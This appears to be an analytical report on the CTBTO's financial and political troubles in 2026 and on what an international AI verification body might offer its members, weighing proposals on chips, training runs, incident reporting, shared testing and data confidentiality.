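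European governments were already worried about the Preparatory Commission's finances. At its June 2026 session, the European Union asked the Secretariat to keep sharing its contingency plans for the "current financial situation". In August the EU urged countries in arrears to pay "without further delay", as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026). The EU did not name the United States, whose debt could do more damage than any other member's.

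News of further American restrictions came in October. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026), a brief for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, mentions two leading non-proliferation agencies in its summary but does not name them there. One is probably the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In November its director-general told members that it was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). The other is more likely to be the International Atomic Energy Agency than the CTBTO, because it is much larger and better known. But that is a guess, and the restrictions may cover the CTBTO as well.

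According to Stricker, the State Department had credited both agencies with directly advancing American security, economic interests and global stability, but this praise did not protect them. The CTBTO may be no better off than the OPCW at the end of 2026, despite the civil uses of its data. If the United States pays nothing for the year, the CTBTO will lose about 22% of its contributions, nearly as large a share as the OPCW is missing.

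### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a very small nuclear test at Lop Nur, its former test site, on 22 June 2020. American officials relied partly on a signal from an IMS seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, and put its magnitude at 2.75.

Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, responded on 17 February that the station had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. They were far below the size of a 500-tonne nuclear explosion, roughly the smallest the network can reliably detect, and the data alone could not show what had caused them. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Kimball, likewise calls the data from the CTBTO and other civilian networks inconclusive.

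A rough calculation shows why. For a well-coupled explosion in hard rock, seismologists often use the relation

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. A magnitude of 2.75 gives about 5 tonnes of TNT, which an ordinary chemical blast could match. But a large underground cavity can muffle an explosion by a factor of up to about 70, so a nuclear test of nearly 400 tonnes could in principle produce the same signal. So could a small earthquake.

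China denied the accusation. Trump has also accused Russia of secret testing, which Russia denies. In response to Trump's earlier order, in late 2025, to start testing "on an equal basis", Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports that Floyd had been to Moscow to argue against a return to testing, and that he wants China, Russia and the United States to ratify the treaty together.

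The dispute returned the CTBTO to the centre of nuclear politics, which no tsunami has done. The accuser cited a CTBTO station, sceptics cited the organisation's analysis, and governments had a new reason to defend it. In August, Norway (2026) told the member states' technical working group that they must keep the ability to "rigorously assess allegations or indications of undeclared nuclear explosive tests". This argument for funding and maintaining the network rests entirely on its main job of detecting nuclear tests.

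This attention is risky, though. Any finding about Lop Nur would displease either the United States, the largest contributor, or China, another major one. The honest answer is that the data are inconclusive, but that revives an objection that helped to defeat the treaty in 1999, that very small tests might escape detection. The CTBTO has made this worse by overstating its case. In October 2025 Floyd said that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (CTBTO, 2025). Four months later he had to explain that it could not identify two events at a known test site.

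On-site inspections might have settled the matter, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force. The United States has helped to prevent that by not ratifying, and inspections were also the part of the system that the Bush administration refused to fund. Kimball proposes that the nuclear powers agree to voluntary checks at their former test sites in the meantime. Experts suggested something similar in 2005, and some governments dismissed it as premature.

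China and Russia, the accused countries, have not punished the CTBTO so far. Both paid their 2025 contributions in full, and by 23 August 2026 both had paid part of their 2026 contributions. The American shortfall for 2025 came before Floyd's statement, so the statement cannot have caused it. Whether the statement will affect later payments is not yet known.

### Leaving UNESCO

The Trump administration has been much harsher on UNESCO, whose approval the American tsunami centres need to keep receiving IMS data. The administration announced in July 2025 that the United States would leave UNESCO, and the withdrawal takes effect at the end of December 2026.

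This need not cut off the tsunami centres. UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, which handles tsunami warning, is open to any member of the UN system, and the United States stayed in it during both earlier absences from UNESCO (1984 to 2003 and 2019 to 2023). The American agreement with the CTBTO dates from 2014 or earlier, so it has already outlasted one withdrawal. UNESCO also has good reason to keep approving the centres, since many Pacific countries rely on Hawaii's alerts. The more likely risk is that UNESCO will have less money for the commission and American officials less say over how it is spent.

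In January 2026 Trump also signed an order to end American support for 66 other international bodies. LAist's *US to exit 66 international organizations in further retreat from global cooperation* names many of them, but not the CTBTO. The administration's complaints about UNESCO have nothing to do with tsunamis, so it may still value tsunami warnings, but UNESCO's useful work on them was not enough to keep the United States in the organisation.

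## What an AI monitoring body could offer besides verification

The CTBTO built its network to detect nuclear tests, and most other uses of the data came later. No international body yet verifies limits on artificial intelligence (AI) development, so anyone designing one can still decide what else it should offer its members. Recent proposals concentrate on what the body would measure.

### Chips, training runs and model tests

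Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Their treaty, led by the United States and China, would limit training runs, in which many specialised chips adjust the numbers inside an AI model until it performs well. A run's size is the number of arithmetical operations (FLOP) it takes.

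The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit some existing models exceed. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to give a technical body access to all the training code and data, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing at the site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

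A simple calculation shows how the limits on training runs and clusters fit together:

t = C / (n × r)

Here t is the length of a run in seconds, C its size in FLOP, n the number of chips and r the speed of each. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at full speed, so 16 of them would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about a week to reach 10²². An unmonitored cluster of this size is therefore too slow for a banned run, but fast enough for one that the developer should have reported. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years of such progress, the two-year run would take 27 days, which is why they want to restrict research as well as chips.

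The main benefit they offer members, which they call a positive incentive to join, is permission to own and make AI chips under supervision. Non-members would find it very hard to buy the chips. This benefit is closer to a licence than a service, since many countries can buy these chips today without a treaty. They also suggest pooling resources at an early stage, so that countries could benefit from AI without paying for a full programme of their own.

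*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) considers a narrower deal in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. AI companies and cloud providers would keep tamper-evident records of chip use, and a jointly run secretariat would check these records against chip inventories. Neither country would have to stop developing AI. The verification itself would be the benefit, because it would give each country warning of what the other was doing.

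In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory tests of advanced AI models before release. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI crosses agreed thresholds. This call comes closest to planning wider benefits, because governments would share reports of serious incidents and countries in every region would have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

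| Proposal | What it would measure | What members would get |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Chips, chip production, data centres, training runs and research | Supervised use of AI chips |
| Daley | Declared training runs and records of chip use | Warning of a rival's large training runs |
| Call by 21 countries | Model tests and safety incidents | Incident reports and access to evaluation |

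Others want benefits to be central to the agreement. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's proposal for the UN to convene an International Artificial Intelligence Agency by 2028, based on a new "Grand Bargain" for global collaboration.

### What they take from the CTBTO

Several writers on AI verification cite the test-ban system, mostly for its history. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the monitoring network. This suggests that joint technical work can begin before governments agree on a treaty, though Daley thinks AI could not wait two decades. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the network alongside a 1988 experiment in which American and Soviet scientists tested seismic monitoring together. Scher and colleagues list the test-ban treaty among precedents for letting states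 use their own satellites and intelligence to check compliance.

The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) comes closest to claiming a political benefit. It argues that Australia gained technical skill and political standing by hosting 21 of the network's facilities, and could now do the same in AI verification. But the benefit went to Australia rather than the CTBTO, and it came from running stations, not from tsunami warnings or whale research. None of these arguments seems to rely on the network's civil uses.

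### The IAEA's bargain

The IAEA is a more popular model for an AI monitoring body than the CTBTO. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks it with the chemical weapons inspectorate as one of the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. Unlike the CTBTO, the IAEA promised benefits besides verification from the start. Its statute, in force since 1957, directs it to enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity throughout the world".

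The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 tied such benefits to inspections. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, the treaty affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all its members.

The IAEA delivers much of its side of the bargain through its technical cooperation programme. The agency's *Management of Technical Cooperation for Development* lists support for health, food, water, industry, energy planning and radiation safety. A country might get training and equipment for treating cancer with radiation. World Nuclear News' *IAEA welcomes technical cooperation growth* reports that every member state is eligible, but the programme concentrates on less developed countries.

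The IAEA can choose technical cooperation projects to suit its members' needs, whereas the CTBTO can offer only what its sensors happen to record, plus help in using it. But the IAEA has to raise money for its projects, while the CTBTO would record an earthquake even if no tsunami centre wanted the data.

The clearest evidence that the programme attracts support is its funding. The IAEA reports that its Peaceful Uses Initiative, which grew out of a proposal at the NPT's 2010 review conference, has raised more than €200 million for over 400 projects. That is about €500,000 a project, so Japan's entire gift to the CTBTO after Fukushima would have paid for only one or two.

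These donations show that governments will pay for nuclear medicine and better crops, but not that the projects make anyone more willing to accept or fund inspections. States can also qualify for help without joining the NPT. India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the IAEA but have never joined the treaty, so the programme has a weakness much like the CTBTO's, whose data go to states that have signed but not ratified the test-ban treaty.

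*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that states accepted expensive and intrusive nuclear inspections because they strongly believed in the danger. This explanation fits the most powerful members better than one based on benefits, since rich countries receive little technical cooperation. Poorer members may still have joined partly for that help.

Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing when countries adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. If technical cooperation builds support for verification, countries that received more help should have adopted the protocol sooner than similar countries that received less. The comparison would have to allow for the possibility that the agency gives more help to cooperative governments.

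An AI agency of this kind could offer computing time, trained staff or the use of advanced models. That would cost far more than sharing data it already had, and the use of this help would need monitoring, because chips that run a hospital's diagnostic software can also train other models.

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" doubt that such an agency could work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews objections that AI develops faster than institutions can respond and that governments lack the shared sense of danger that followed Hiroshima. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy calls the idea unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control.

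Training an advanced model takes a great deal of physical equipment, even though the finished model is only software. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that, if trends continue, the largest training runs in 2030 will each use 5 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Inspectors could hardly miss a declared site of that size, but a hidden one would be harder to find.

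### Five possible by-products

By-products of monitoring would cost less than technical cooperation, but they depend on what the body measures. The proposals mostly don't specify this, so the table is inferred from the kinds of data that AI monitoring would produce.

| By-product | Source of the data | Who would gain | What could leak | Closest CTBT case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of software flaws and AI-enabled attacks | Model tests, companies' checks for misuse | Software makers, cyber agencies | Flaws that nobody has fixed | Tsunami warning |
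| Incident data | Developers' reports | Regulators, other developers | Company secrets, embarrassing failures | Ruthenium and Nyonoksa |
| Shared test methods | The body's own testing work | Countries without large AI companies | Test questions, hints for attackers | Analysis software for national data centres |
| Statistics on computing and energy | Chip registers, power meters | Energy ministries, grid operators, economists | Size, location and timing of projects | Ocean temperature research |
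| Vetted research access | Training records, test results, models | Safety researchers | Trade secrets, the models themselves | vDEC contracts |

**Early warning** seems the most valuable. Inspectors testing a new model before release might see it break into a widely used program through an unknown flaw. They could then tell the program's maker, which could repair the flaw before criminals found it with a similar model.

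The difference from tsunami warning is that publicity makes an unrepaired flaw more dangerous. If each government that hears about it has a chance p of leaking or exploiting it, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of n governments does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is only 1%, telling 10 governments carries a risk of about 10%. Telling 187, the number of CTBT signatories, raises it to 85%. The body would have to tell the maker first and most governments only after the repair, so it could not give its members the equal and immediate access that makes the CTBTO's data attractive.

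Whether the body could warn of attacks also depends on which proposal governments adopt. A register of chips or a power meter might show that a data centre is busy, but not that somebody is using a model to attack a bank. Warning of attacks would require information about how people use finished models, so an agreement limited to training runs might produce no early warnings. Some companies already look for misuse, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how hard it would be for inspectors to monitor how models are used.

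**Incident data** is already on the political agenda. The 21-country statement calls on governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, and IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a series of international meetings of AI scientists, also calls for incident reporting. With shared reports, a developer could check its own models for a fault found elsewhere, and a regulator in a small country could learn from accidents that happen only in other countries.

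But the developer usually holds the evidence and has reason to play it down, much as Russia could control the data from its own radionuclide stations in 2019. Developers would be even more reluctant to report incidents if the same body punished violations. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a violation could lead to sanctions or, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. A company that had made an honest mistake would hesitate to report it to such a body. Companies would probably report incidents more fully to a separate office that could pass reports to inspectors only in cases of serious danger.

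**Shared test methods** are the most promising candidate, because the body would create them itself and could give them away without revealing much about any member. A government without a large AI industry could use them to check a model before putting it into its hospitals or tax office. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic called for shared international testing standards, according to Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN, Warn Against* (2026).

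The CTBTO similarly gives national data centres the software its own analysts use. But an AI developer that knows a test's questions can train its model to pass, so the body could publish its methods and some examples while keeping the actual questions secret. It would have to be more careful with tests of dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, since an attacker may learn what to try from the method alone.

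**Statistics on computing and energy** would be useful to people who have no interest in arms control. Grid operators need to know how much new demand to expect, and economists would like reliable figures on where AI chips are. The Lowy Institute's article cites early research suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other computing, and proposes trials in working data centres. The meters used for this could also supply energy statistics.

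Delaying the data's release would remove some of the risk, as it would with ocean recordings. Last year's electricity use is a poor guide to this month's training run. But a data centre stays in the same place for many years, so a list of sites would still help a spy or saboteur long after it was compiled.

**Research access** could follow the CTBTO's vDEC contracts. Records of how models behave during training, which few people outside the companies can see, would help researchers study why models deceive users or ignore instructions. Lending out copies, as the CTBTO can do with its recordings, would be riskier with AI models, because a copied model could be worth billions and would be impossible to recall.

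A safer arrangement would keep the data where they are. Researchers would send in a program, staff would run it, and only the result would leave. Scher and colleagues already want similar precautions for inspectors, whose access would be logged and who could not take away storage devices. Even with the data kept in place, somebody could ask many harmless-looking questions and combine the answers to infer protected information. Daley recommends testing monitoring systems for this kind of leak.

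### Nobody owns an earthquake

All five candidates face a problem that the CTBTO largely avoided. Most useful data about an AI training run is somebody's commercial property, and some of it is a military secret. By contrast, most of what the CTBTO's sensors record, such as earthquakes and whale calls, belongs to nobody. Its sensitive recordings, such as those of a lost submarine or an exploding missile, are exceptions.

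*From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, praises the test-ban network because governments share the instruments and every signatory receives the full data stream. The network measures explosions directly instead of auditing governments' own reports. AI monitoring, however, would mostly be auditing, since developers would declare their training runs and inspectors would check the declarations.

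Radioactive clouds and underwater sounds also cross borders, which is how other countries' instruments recorded the ruthenium release and the loss of the San Juan. Satellites and intelligence agencies may notice the heat data centres give off and the power they use. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead, on the grounds that hidden data centres are very hard to find. If a country withheld data about its AI projects, other members might have little to replace it with.

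Equal access would therefore be very hard to preserve. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body passes everything it learns to the United States and China, while other members may receive only a summary of model tests. That would suit the two leading powers but prevent many by-products. Outsiders found new uses for CTBTO data because they had the recordings. If only inspectors see the AI data, the body will offer only the uses its own staff think of.

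AI capabilities are also harder to measure. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), IAEA inspectors rely on physical evidence that has no equivalent for AI capabilities. They can check nuclear material without being as capable as the people they inspect, but testing what an advanced model can do may require skills close to those of its developers. An AI monitoring body might therefore struggle to produce test results that companies and governments respect.

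Daley describes a cycle in which a country that fears spying limits what inspectors can see. The other side becomes less certain that the country is complying and asks for more access, which makes the country more fearful. By-products could make this cycle worse, because every additional user of the data gives the country another reason to refuse access. At the CTBTO, civil uses at worst annoyed a host that might switch off a few stations, but in an AI agreement they could contribute to a major power's decision not to join.

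### How much the safeguards would save

The usual answer to secrecy is to publish only totals, but totals hide little when two countries dominate. If the United States has x₁ chips and China x₂, the body might publish only

T = x₁ + x₂

If the total covers only the United States and China, the American government can subtract its own figure and get China's exactly. Adding many small countries barely helps. If the United States has 60% of the chips, China 30% and all other countries 10%, the American government can still estimate China's share to within a few percentage points by roughly guessing the rest. The body could add random errors to the total, but errors large enough to hide China's share would make the figure almost useless to a grid planner. Totals for a region with many companies of similar size would be safer.

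Daley proposes a more ambitious safeguard called "filterability". The monitoring system would separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else, and the inspected country could check what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. Methods for doing this have worked on six narrowly defined tasks, but Daley doubts that anyone has shown they would hold up against a hostile government.

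Filtering an AI monitor's data down to what verification needs would make verification more acceptable, but it would remove the extra information that other uses depend on. A perfectly filtered monitor would report only whether a training run broke the rules, which would give a grid operator or a safety researcher nothing to use. Designers would have to choose in advance which extra information to let through and persuade every inspected party to accept it, instead of waiting for unexpected uses to emerge, as the CTBTO did.

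Side missions could also distract the body from its main task, as some CTBTO members feared when that organization began sharing tsunami data. Software can forward seismic recordings, but checking incident reports and supervising researchers would take staff time. Distraction could also do more harm than at the CTBTO, because an inspector who discovers a banned training run after somebody has copied the finished model is too late to stop it.

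A separate organisation could protect the inspectors' time and their secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes four kinds of institution, which would assess the science, set and monitor standards, widen access to AI, and carry out safety research. Some of this work has already begun outside any verification system. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in 2026, with a first report from its independent scientific panel, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

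Separating help from inspection has a political drawback, however, because a government can accept tests and expertise from one organisation and refuse inspectors from another. The help may also give it no reason to support the inspectors. The IAEA keeps both functions in separate departments of one agency. That would be a sensible compromise for test methods and training, but incident reports probably need a stronger barrier between them and the inspectors.

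### Whose support the benefits might win

The United States and China, whose consent matters most, have less to gain from by-products than some other countries because they have their own laboratories, testers and intelligence agencies. Neither signed the September 2026 call, nor did Britain, France, Japan or India. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would initially pay the body's whole regular budget, so smaller members' gratitude for by-products would not bring it money.

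A more direct way to influence reluctant countries is to make something valuable depend on compliance. The IDAIS statement suggests tying market access to global AI standards, and Scher and colleagues suggest doing the same with access to chips. Either could put far more pressure on a government than useful statistics could. But both need the cooperation of the countries that control those markets and chips, including the two that are hardest to persuade.

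By-products could matter more to countries in between, which have no leading AI company but control something the inspectors need. Australia hosts 160 data centres, with 90 more in development, and the Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Both countries signed the September call. Daley notes that even a deal between Washington and Beijing would depend on other countries that host chips and cloud services. Shared tests and early incident reports would help these governments, and in return they could open their data centres to inspectors or help to track equipment.
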